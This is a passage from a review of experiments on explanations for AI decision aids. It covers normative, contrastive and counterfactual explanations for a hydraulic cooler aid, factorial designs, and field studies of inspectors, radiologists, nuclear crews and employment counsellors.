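In the 2023 experiment, 24 people used a machine-learning aid for maintaining a hydraulic system. Normative explanations reduced the time they took to decide and the workload they reported. Adding contrastive explanations also made them better at telling the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. The summary's heading lists trust as a possible benefit, but there are no results on trust in the findings beneath it.

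People may have saved time because checking was easier or because they checked less. The saving is useful if they discriminated as well as before, especially in a plant that produces many reports a day, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a slight decline in discrimination. It is also unclear whether people who saw both types of explanation kept the full saving, since a contrast gives them more to read.

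The gain in discrimination is the more important result, because operators need discrimination to catch the aid's mistakes. It agrees with the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, where seeing several species helped, but not with the insulin experiments, where contrasts did not clearly improve decisions.

The 2021 and 2023 results do not show that normative and contrastive explanations work better than feature weights and decision rules. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ. The 2021 results are compatible with a large improvement in rejecting wrong advice, perhaps as large as the one in 2023. Researchers would have to compare the explanations in the same experiment to find out which work better.

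Significant results from small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effect, because only unusually large estimates pass the threshold. Gelman gives an example in which the true effect is 0.7 standard errors and the power is 10%. The estimates that reach significance average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true effect. The 2023 experiment may have had much higher power, so its estimate was not necessarily exaggerated threefold, but a repetition would probably find a smaller effect.

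### Adding counterfactual explanations

In the 2025 follow-up, Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson added counterfactual explanations to the normative and contrastive ones. Another 24 people did the same hydraulic diagnosis task. Gentile reports that counterfactuals reduced false alarms and "showed potential" to reduce decision time and workload, but advises caution about these benefits. The summary's heading describes the improvement in reliance as minor.

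Gentile does not define "false alarm" in the summary. Depending on which convention described earlier applies, fewer false alarms could mean that people rejected correct advice less often, accepted wrong advice less often, or reported fewer faults in sound components.

Under any of these conventions, a lower rate is evidence of better discrimination only if the hit rate did not also fall. Gentile reports that contrastive explanations improved discrimination itself, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for counterfactuals.

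The time saving, if real, would be surprising, since adding a counterfactual slowed decisions in Lee and Chew's experiment. A counterfactual might save time if it gave operators information they would otherwise have to work out from the other explanations, such as how far a reading is from the decision boundary. Given Gentile's caution, however, the saving needs confirming before anyone tries to explain it.

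### What adding one type at a time leaves open

As Gentile describes them, the two experiments built up a display in steps, starting with normative explanations, then adding contrastive ones and finally counterfactuals. This design suits a plant that already shows normative and contrastive explanations, because its managers need to know whether counterfactuals would improve that display, not how they would perform alone.

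The drawback is that the value of each type may depend on its place in the sequence. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations can overlap. For the cooler, both might point to the oil temperature as the reason for "reduced performance". Whichever came second would then seem to add little, because people would already have the most useful information. The minor improvement from counterfactuals in 2025 may therefore reflect their being added last as much as their usefulness.

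Psychotherapy researchers have met the same problem. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a trial by Jacobson and colleagues that compared three versions of a treatment for depression. One group received only behavioural activation, which encourages patients to resume activities. A second group also worked on changing negative thoughts, and a third worked on deeper beliefs as well. The three groups did about equally well, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation was sufficient. But every group received it, so the trial could not show what it contributed or whether the other parts would have worked without it.

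Three components can be present or absent in eight combinations, and that trial tested three of them. For explanations, the eight displays would be:

- no explanation
- normative only
- contrastive only
- counterfactual only
- normative and contrastive
- normative and counterfactual
- contrastive and counterfactual
- all three

A full factorial experiment would test all eight combinations of the three explanation types. The main effect of contrastive explanations would be the average result for the four displays that include them, minus the average for the four that don't. The experiment could also estimate the interaction between any two types and test whether it changes when the third is present.

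The following invented figures show why the missing displays matter. Suppose that sensitivity (d′) is 1.10 with the plain display, 1.10 with normative explanations and 1.53 when contrastive ones are added. This resembles the pattern that Gentile reports for 2023. The result for contrastive explanations alone could still be any of these:

| d′ with contrastive only | Interaction | What it would mean for discrimination |
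|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | (1.53 − 1.10) − (1.53 − 1.10) = 0 | The normative part adds nothing |
| 1.10 | (1.53 − 1.10) − (1.10 − 1.10) = 0.43 | The contrast works only with the normative part |
| 1.80 | (1.53 − 1.10) − (1.80 − 1.10) = −0.27 | The normative part gets in the way |

In the middle case, a designer would keep both normative and contrastive explanations. In the last case, dropping the normative explanation would improve discrimination, but operators might lose the time it saved. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases without testing contrastive explanations alone.

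### The cost of a full factorial experiment

Separating the types would take many more participants. Gelman calculates that detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect takes 16 times as many people. In a balanced experiment, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect, so the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, making up that factor of four takes 4² times the sample. If 24 participants were just enough to detect the main effect, the interaction would need 384.

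The multiplier depends on the kind of interaction. If a contrast helps only when people also see a normative explanation, as in the middle row of the table, the interaction is twice the main effect, so the same sample is enough for both. If the normative explanation merely weakens the contrast, as in the last row, the multiplier is close to 16. An experiment of moderate size could therefore detect whether one type of explanation depends entirely on another, but not whether one slightly strengthens or weakens the other.

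Few experiments in psychology meet this standard. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that, in 159 studies from influential journals, the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. Its simulations show that a mixed design, in which one factor varies between people and another within each person, can increase power without adding participants. In an experiment on explanations, some people might always see counterfactuals and others never, while everyone would see displays with and without contrasts. Sessions would also be shorter than if each person saw all eight displays, which, at 12 cases per display, would require twice as many cases as the 2021 experiment.

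A fractional factorial design saves effort by leaving out some combinations. Watkins and Newbold describe a trial of online therapy for depression that studied seven components with 32 combinations instead of the full 128. For three types of explanation, a half-size design could test each type alone and all three together. But this design could not separate the main effect of normative explanations from the interaction between contrastive and counterfactual ones. Researchers would have to assume that the interaction was negligible, even though interactions are the reason for studying combinations.

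A simpler experiment is often enough. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* warns that separating the effects of a combined treatment's parts may require a prohibitively large sample. A plant that only needs to know whether a display with all three explanations improves on its present one can compare just those two displays, and use the participants it saves to get a more precise answer.

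A full factorial experiment would also need displays that isolate each type of explanation, and these are hard to design. The contrastive display for the cooler gave the usual temperature ranges for "reduced performance" and "normal", but the range for "reduced performance" is already a normative explanation. To show the contrast alone, a designer would have to leave out the typical values and state only that temperature favoured "reduced performance" over "normal" by 2.0 points. If that version did worse than the display with both ranges, the reason could be the missing normative information or that operators find degrees easier to understand than points.

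## Why a combination might help or hinder

A display that shows normative, contrastive and counterfactual explanations together gives the operator more information about the aid, but also more to read. The argument for combining them has four steps:

1. Each type answers a different question.
2. Operators need more than one of these answers to judge whether advice is right.
3. Operators will read the explanations and put them together correctly.
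4. Their decisions will improve enough to justify the extra time and attention.

If any of these steps fails, an extra explanation may add little. This could be why Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson found only a minor improvement when they added counterfactuals last.

### Different questions, overlapping answers

For the hypothetical cooler at 55 °C and 9.5 litres a minute, the three questions are easy to tell apart: whether the machine resembles others with reduced performance, why the aid did not report "normal", and how far the reading is from the point where the aid's answer would change.

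The three explanations overlap more in their answers than in the questions they address. A contrastive explanation that gives both usual ranges (40 to 46 °C for "normal" and 52 to 58 °C for "reduced performance") includes the normative explanation. It also shows that the reading is 3 to 9 °C past the switching point. The counterfactual explanation puts that point at 47 °C, so the exact margin is 8 °C. But ordinary measurement error could not explain even a 3 °C margin, so knowing the exact figure does not change the decision.

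Now suppose the reading is 48 °C at the same flow. The aid still reports "reduced performance", but the reading is outside both usual ranges, so the contrast doesn't help much. The counterfactual shows a margin of only 1 °C, which is small enough to be measurement error. For a simple aid like this one, the counterfactual adds most when a reading falls between the two ranges. With 68 features, the explanations would probably overlap less, because usual ranges for single features can't show a boundary that depends on many features together.

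An operator can learn some things only by comparing two explanations. Suppose training had gone wrong, and the counterfactual gave 43 °C as the switching temperature at an ordinary flow. This is inside the usual range for normal coolers, so the operator can see that the aid would misjudge a healthy cooler at 45 °C. Neither explanation alone would show this to someone who didn't already know how hot healthy coolers run. The operator also gets this warning while the aid's advice about the present cooler, at 55 °C, is still right.

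### Which errors each type can expose

Operators need more than one type of explanation only if one type misses errors that another would reveal. The table applies the earlier examples to four ways the cooler's aid could wrongly report "reduced performance".

| Cause of the error | Normative examples | Contrast with "normal" | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small measurement error near the boundary | Little help | Some help, if the reading is between the ranges | Shows that the margin is small |
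| Fault missing from the training data | Helps if the display shows how distant the examples are | Little help | Little help |
| Faulty threshold | Some help, if the reading is unusual for the reported state | Helps if the reading is usual for "normal" | Helps if the operator knows the right threshold |
| Badly drifting thermometer | No help | Identifies temperature as the reading to check | Identifies temperature as the reading to check |

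The best reason to show more than one explanation is that an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of error to expect. But if a plant's records show that most of its decision aid's errors have the same cause, one well-chosen explanation could be enough. An operator can't detect a drifting thermometer from any combination of these explanations alone, because all three use its reading.

### Reading the explanations and weighing them together

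Operators may pay less attention to explanations when a decision aid is confident in its answer. In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano asked participants to rank what had mattered to their decisions. The applicant's details always came first. When the classifier's confidence was low, the explanation ranked about equally with the information about the classifier (its answer, confidence and accuracy). When its confidence was high, the explanation came last. These rankings are self-reported, but they suggest that operators might not scrutinise a confident wrong answer, however many explanations accompany it.

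Operators who do read all three explanations can still give them too much weight. If the cooler's aid is right five times in six, the odds that its advice is correct are 5 to 1. Suppose the normative explanation shows that the reading is well inside the usual range for the reported state, and this doubles the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. An operator who treats the contrastive and counterfactual explanations as separate evidence, each doubling the odds again, arrives at 40 to 1, or 98%. But all three explanations come from the same classifier and the same temperature reading. If the other two only restate the first, the correct probability is still 91%, and the operator has underestimated the chance of an error by a factor of almost four.

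A further risk is that explanations make the aid seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, describe a 2026 experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI system's help. Some of them also saw which features had influenced its answer. The researchers counted harmful changes of mind, in which a person gave up a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation. They found two opposing effects:

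- Explanations were directly associated with fewer harmful changes of mind.
- Explanations also increased trust in the system's competence and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, and both of these were associated with more harmful changes of mind.

The study found no comparable pattern for helpful changes of mind. The indirect effect through trust is less certain than the effect of explanations on trust, because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but not how much each person trusted the system. People who trusted it more may have differed in other ways. No participant saw several types of explanation. Still, if one explanation can make a system seem more competent, three might strengthen that impression, even when they repeat the same information.

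### When checking is worth the effort

Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what the operator would otherwise do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice. People can accept the advice with almost no effort, or they can solve the task themselves or check the advice. They weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking worth the effort by making it much easier than doing the task unaided.

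Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. In some conditions, the display also highlighted a path to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighted paths made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. When the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but checking it took more work. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. In a small exploratory test, the path turned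 blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone, or fewer credits for solving it with a highlighted path as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in small ones. They also valued a highlighted path at about 19 credits more than written directions.

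A path that reaches the maze's exit without crossing a wall proves that the suggestion is right, whereas a temperature range or a switching point for the cooler only describes the aid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations give a rough idea of how a system works without showing whether its answer is true. For the cooler, an explanation can make checking easier mainly by directing the operator to the right instrument.

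The account can be applied to the number of explanations with a simple formula. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, h the share of wrong advice that a check catches, V the value of catching one error, and t the time the check takes. If V is measured in seconds of the operator's time, and checking never leads the operator to reject correct advice, the average net value of a check is

qhV − t

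For the cooler, q is one sixth. The other figures in the table are invented.

| What the operator does | t (seconds) | h | Net value if V is 10 minutes | Net value if V is 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks without explanations | 120 | 0.90 | −30 | 420 |
| Checks with the normative explanation | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 110 |
| Checks with normative and contrastive | 25 | 0.60 | 35 | 335 |
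| Checks with all three | 40 | 0.65 | 25 | 350 |

If catching an error is worth ten minutes, an operator without explanations does best to accept everything. One explanation makes a quick check worthwhile, and adding the contrast makes it more worthwhile by directing the operator to the thermometer. Adding the counterfactual helps the operator catch another 5% of wrong advice but takes another 15 seconds, which is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than 30 minutes. At 60 minutes, all three explanations are better than two, but the slow check without explanations is better still. In that case, a display that encourages operators to replace the slow check with a quick one could do harm.

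Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard an explanation was to use, not how many there were, so this extends their account. The extension also assumes that each explanation adds reading time, though counterfactuals may have saved time in the 2025 Toronto experiment.

### Experiments that combined explanations

Some recommendations to combine explanations go beyond their evidence. Cau and Spano suggest combining styles so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, but nobody in their loan experiment saw more than one style, so it could not test this suggestion. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations but seemed to decide more accurately with them, although the gain in accuracy (p = .015) did not meet the study's significance threshold of .01.

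Casolin and colleagues tested a combination in their bird experiment. Besides the groups that saw no explanation or two example photographs, one group saw highlights on the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier, and another saw example photographs with similar highlights. The table adds these two groups to the earlier figures for switching to correct advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR).

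| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.99 | −0.72 |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.55 | −0.71 |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.79 | −0.42 |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.61 | −0.30 |

People given the combination accepted the most advice, both correct and wrong. Their sensitivity (d′) was lower than with examples alone or no explanation. However, neither acceptance rate differed significantly between the combination and examples alone, and the d′ values are rough. Casolin and colleagues also entered 50% for any participant who had no relevant disagreements with the classifier, which pulls the group averages towards 50%.

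The combination had little chance of helping, because Casolin and colleagues deliberately chose examples and highlights that conveyed roughly the same information. They wanted to compare styles without giving one group more information than another. The result is therefore a reason not to repeat information, but it is weak evidence about explanations that answer different questions. Casolin and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded people, though they report no measure of workload. They also mention an experiment by Robbemond and colleagues in which combining formats, such as text and pictures, improved decisions.

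Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested a combination with more complementary parts in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*. They asked 262 people with experience of chronic pain to try an app that recommended ways of coping. A visual explanation showed which themes in a person's answers had led to the recommendation. A written explanation gave the reasoning, for example that negative emotions can increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. Each participant used one of these first and then a hybrid of both.

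Of the people who had started with the visual explanation, 84% preferred the hybrid, as did 74% of those who had started with the text. Many said the picture gave a quick overview and the text added detail the picture lacked. But ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the hybrid and either part alone.

Szymanski and colleagues also report that people found the hybrid more useful (p < .001), which is hard to reconcile with their average ratings. On a 100-point scale, people with a low need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking) rated the hybrid 1.6 points more useful than the single explanation, while people with a high need for cognition rated it 3.9 points less useful. Participants always saw the hybrid second, so practice with the app could have affected their ratings. The researchers did not measure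 whether anyone made better decisions, so the experiment supports only the claim that people like combined explanations.

Adding true information can even make the most useful part of an explanation less effective. AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an interview with the cognitive scientist Ulrike Kuhl, describes an online game like the one Suffian and colleagues used, in which the number of aliens depended on the plants that players fed them. One group of players received "upward" counterfactuals, which described a choice that would have produced a better result, and another received "downward" ones, which described a choice that would have produced a worse result. A third group received both kinds, and a fourth received no explanation.

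Players given only upward counterfactuals did best, followed by those given both kinds, and then by those given only downward counterfactuals or none. Kuhl suggests that upward counterfactuals suited the players' motivation because the players were trying to improve their results. The groups did not differ in how they rated the experience, so their ratings would not have shown which feedback worked best.

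For the cooler, a similar mixture would give the temperatures at which the aid would have reported "normal" and "close to failure". An operator who needs only one of these could find the other distracting. Upward counterfactuals may have no special advantage in a plant, where the operator is judging advice rather than trying to get a better result from the model.

### Showing explanations selectively

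An aid could show each explanation only when it is most likely to help, rather than always showing them all. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated aid. After every case, they learned whether the aid had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10.

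These ratings were related to whether people accepted or rejected a diagnosis. In a preliminary study without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the aid's answer might be wrong. For instance, the aid might suggest bronchitis but add that another condition was possible. When the aid gave these reasons only after a trust rating above 8, overreliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23%. Showing them in every case helped less. Among laypeople whose aid overstated its confidence, constant counter-explanations led to worse results at high-trust moments than none. Srinivasan and Thomason think people may examine a warning less closely when it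 always appears.

The researchers also combined two types of explanation without showing them together. Participants saw reasons in favour of the advice when their trust was below 5 and reasons against it when their trust was above 8. This produced more accurate decisions than either type alone. In a separate test with a real language model, the same approach reduced overreliance from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high and underreliance from 65.1% to 44.4% when trust was low.

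It is unclear how much of this benefit came from the content of the explanations. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding, without showing them an explanation, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. Because explanations can change trust, the moments of high trust in one group may have involved different people and cases from those in another.

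This method would be hard to copy in a plant, because operators are unlikely to rate their trust after every report and may not learn for weeks whether the aid was right about a cooler. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each interaction instead, but none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. An aid could more easily use something it can calculate, such as the distance to the decision boundary. It might show the counterfactual only when that distance is small enough for measurement error to matter, but Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments did not test this.

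Another option is to let operators request explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared four types of explanation that people could request while judging job applicants. One type gave statistics about the training data, which is close to a normative explanation, and another combined such statistics with explanations of the model. Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between the four types, so the hybrid showed no clear advantage over its parts. People who requested help were less confident in their decisions. If that also holds in plants, operators who are confidently wrong may be the least likely to open an explanation that could correct them.

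### Differences between users

The best number of explanations could also depend on the operator, since people who enjoy effortful thinking might make better use of them. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, however, this trait, known as need for cognition, made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .78) or to how difficult people found the task (p = .47).

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) later combined data from 242 participants in the loan and job-applicant experiments. They compared explanations of how each feature contributed to a particular answer with more general summaries of the model's rules. When the classifier was wrong and reported low confidence, people low in need for cognition accepted fewer of its answers with the feature-based explanations than with the summaries, while people high in need for cognition accepted more.

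This difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = .041), but it was based on only 133 decisions. The improvement among people low in need for cognition was not significant by itself (p = .10). Feature-based explanations may have given the more analytical participants more reasons to believe a wrong answer, though the analysis did not test why the groups differed.

This and the lower ratings that people high in need for cognition gave the hybrid health explanations are reason to doubt that such people always benefit from more explanation. The evidence is too weak to justify using a personality questionnaire to choose each operator's display. Plant managers could learn more by giving operators practice cases with known answers and recording which display helps each of them catch the aid's mistakes.

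## Evidence from industrial workers and realistic settings

Few of the experiments described so far tested people who do the job in question. Other studies have tested factory workers, nuclear plant crews and other professionals, or used tasks modelled on their work. None of these studies isolates the effect of normative, contrastive or counterfactual explanations, so they can show whether explanations help people at work, but not which of the three types is best.

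### Showing inspectors where to look

The clearest benefit comes from a study at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers approved or rejected circuit boards from photographs, using an aid that gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the aid could be wrong. About half, chosen at random, saw only the score. The rest also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the picture that the software marked as possible defects.

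A heatmap gives only a location, so it is not a normative, contrastive or counterfactual explanation. However, Senoner and colleagues also gave both groups a picture of a faultless board, as Siemens normally does. This picture resembles a normative explanation of "faultless", and the heatmaps had their effect in addition to it.

Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 boards, of which 28 were defective. Of the 56 participants, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two for obvious misbehaviour, such as approving every board. The other 48 averaged almost 14 years of experience and made 9,600 judgements in total.

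| Measure | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct advice wrongly overridden | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of faultless boards that they approved. The difference of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. Workers with heatmaps were not significantly faster or slower (p = .38).

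The published accuracy figures imply that the aid was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so a worker who followed all its advice would have made five mistakes. Workers who saw only the score made about 13, nearly all by overriding correct advice, and workers with heatmaps made about three. Without heatmaps, the average worker approved about five defective boards, at least four of which the aid had flagged. The heatmap shows where to look, whereas a low score indicates only that something is wrong somewhere on the board, and a worker who then finds nothing may decide that the aid is mistaken.

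The gain in catching the aid's own mistakes is less certain, because an increase from 86.4% to 96.9% of five boards is only about half a board per worker. Long experience was not essential to benefit from the heatmaps, which also raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with non-experts recruited online.

The study also tested 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% (p = .010), but radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions (90.4%). Those with heatmaps were less likely to override both correct advice (17.9% against 27.6%) and wrong advice (50.8% against 57.7%). The paper's general conclusion that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions therefore applies to the factory workers but not to the radiologists.

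Defects and lesions were more common in these experiments than in normal work, where people might search less carefully. Senoner may also have a commercial interest in the results, since *Augmented intelligence*, by Senoner and Feuerriegel, lists him as chief executive of EthonAI. But he and his co-authors registered their hypotheses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

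Senoner and Feuerriegel also describe a project at a semiconductor factory, where process experts used explanations to see how production variables related to quality problems. They then designed experiments that confirmed the causes, and quality losses fell by more than 50%. This work is closer to maintenance than inspecting photographs is, because the experts had to work out what to change. But the article describes no comparison group that received predictions without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

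### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied what happens when an answer is correct but its explanation misleads people, which the Siemens experiment did not test. They simulated inspection in a chocolate factory in two experiments, each with 30 participants recruited through a university in Dresden. Participants saw a picture of a mould containing 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one was faulty. Before each picture, a simulated aid reported that the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

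The aid could miss a fault, report one in an intact mould, or correctly report a fault but mark the wrong bar. The last error can happen with real software because one program classifies the picture and another estimates which part influenced the answer, and the second can be wrong when the first is right.

The second experiment used only the type of fault that had been hardest to see in the first. Each person judged 150 moulds with boxes and 150 without.

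| What the aid did | Moulds per display | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Time without boxes | Time with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and marked it | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Reported a fault but marked the wrong bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Missed a fault | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Correctly reported no fault | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
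| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

Across all moulds, boxes reduced the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. That benefit depended on the aid being right most of the time. When Müller and colleagues gave each row of the table equal weight, the error rates were almost identical, at 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them. The change in errors was statistically significant only in the first two rows.

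Eye tracking helps explain the harm from misplaced boxes. When a box marked the wrong bar, participants looked at the real fault in 53.6% of cases, compared with 74.9% when there was no box. They also spent a second less searching the rest of the mould. Many apparently checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was fine. But participants varied widely, and only a few almost stopped searching.

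Müller and colleagues discuss this as a risk of relying too much on explanations. It is also underreliance on the aid's advice, because people rejected a correct fault report. The same could happen with the hypothetical cooler. If the aid correctly reports reduced performance but the explanation wrongly identifies flow as the reason, an operator may check the flow meter, find nothing unusual and keep the machine running.

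Misplaced boxes raised errors by 10 percentage points in the first experiment, where many faults were easier to see, and by 25 points in the second. Correctly placed boxes reduced errors by 14 points in the first experiment and 31 in the second. Explanations therefore had larger effects, both helpful and harmful, when people found the task hard. At the second experiment's error rates, boxes would reduce mistakes on correctly reported faults if fewer than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced, although people would probably start ignoring them before misplacement became that common.

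The next table shows the inspection studies on the signal detection scale used earlier, with wrong advice as the signal. The chocolate figures combine the five kinds of case from the second experiment. The values are rough, like the earlier estimates from group averages.

| Participants | Display | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
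| Factory workers | With heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Radiologists | Score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Radiologists | With heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chocolate inspectors | Report only | 73.7% | 23.6% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Chocolate inspectors | With box | 71.2% | 8.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The factory workers became much better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. The radiologists mostly became more willing to accept advice, whether correct or wrong, and the chocolate inspectors showed some of both changes.

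Müller and colleagues' distinction between spotting a fault and recognising it may explain the difference. A missing component on a circuit board is obvious once someone looks at the right place, especially beside a picture of a faultless board, whereas a shadow on a lung still needs interpretation once someone has spotted it. Similarly, pointing the operator to the cooler's thermometer would help most if they had a way to settle the question.

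### Telling operators what automation is doing

Control-room automation often acts on the plant as well as giving advice, so operators need to know what it is doing. Researchers call a display that shows this "transparent". Such a display may not explain any particular recommendation, but the same question applies of whether more information helps.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews operated a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation that manages individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, which regulate quantities like pressure, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, where automation carried out operating procedures and separate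 displays showed its progress, Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the same benefits.

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) may describe the first two experiments. Licensed operators dealt with malfunctioning automation in a full-scale nuclear simulator. One interface reported the automation's activity in graphics and speech, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and automation performed together, but its results suggested changes to the design. The second found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, the evidence for a benefit is less consistent than the 2019 summary suggests, and the details of the display may matter as much as whether it reports the automation's activity at all.

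In the third experiment, from 2009, the automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators helped when a system failed (Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, 2018). The operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant. Slides by Jamieson in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian forum, apparently describe the same experiment. Overall performance was the same with and without the automation, but operators became worse at detecting problems. The displays increased their trust, and they generally liked the design.

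Higher trust combined with poorer detection would be dangerous in a real plant. But the slides compare operators with and without the automation, so either the automation or its displays could have impaired detection. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the experiment as evidence that disclosure can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

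They weigh this risk against the danger of hiding automation, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In both crashes, the sensor was faulty. The flight manual did not mention the software, so the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand. By contrast, electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves lives, and drivers seldom need to know what it is doing. Disclosure is more valuable when a person may have to notice a fault and take over, as the cooler's operator does when a thermometer drifts.

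*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 ship's navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, but showing the system's reasoning slowed their comprehension.

### Professionals with beliefs of their own

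Experience can help an engineer spot an aid's mistakes, but it can also cause trouble when the aid is right for a reason the engineer doesn't expect. The best evidence for this is a field experiment with employment counsellors.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) worked with a public employment service in the European Union. Its counsellors must assess whether each newly registered person is likely to remain unemployed for a year or more. The researchers gave them a classifier that reported each person's risk as low, medium or high, with a numerical score. Counsellors could keep this assessment or replace it with their own.

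The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw only the risk level and score. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six features that had influenced the prediction, selected using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed. The display listed only features that raised the risk when it was high, only features that lowered it when it was low, and three of each when it was medium.

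Explanations led to worse decisions when they conflicted with what the counsellor already believed about a displayed feature. For instance, the classifier tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, which a counsellor might find implausible. Wan and colleagues think such a conflict draws attention to the disputed feature and away from others that matter, so people give it too much weight.

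The researchers collected data on the candidates' employment in December 2021, so they could compare the counsellors' assessments with actual outcomes. The design's main weakness is that they randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors. With only three centres in each group, differences between local staff or labour markets could have affected the comparison. The finding also concerns cases where the explanation displayed a disputed feature, so it does not mean that explanations made decisions worse on average.

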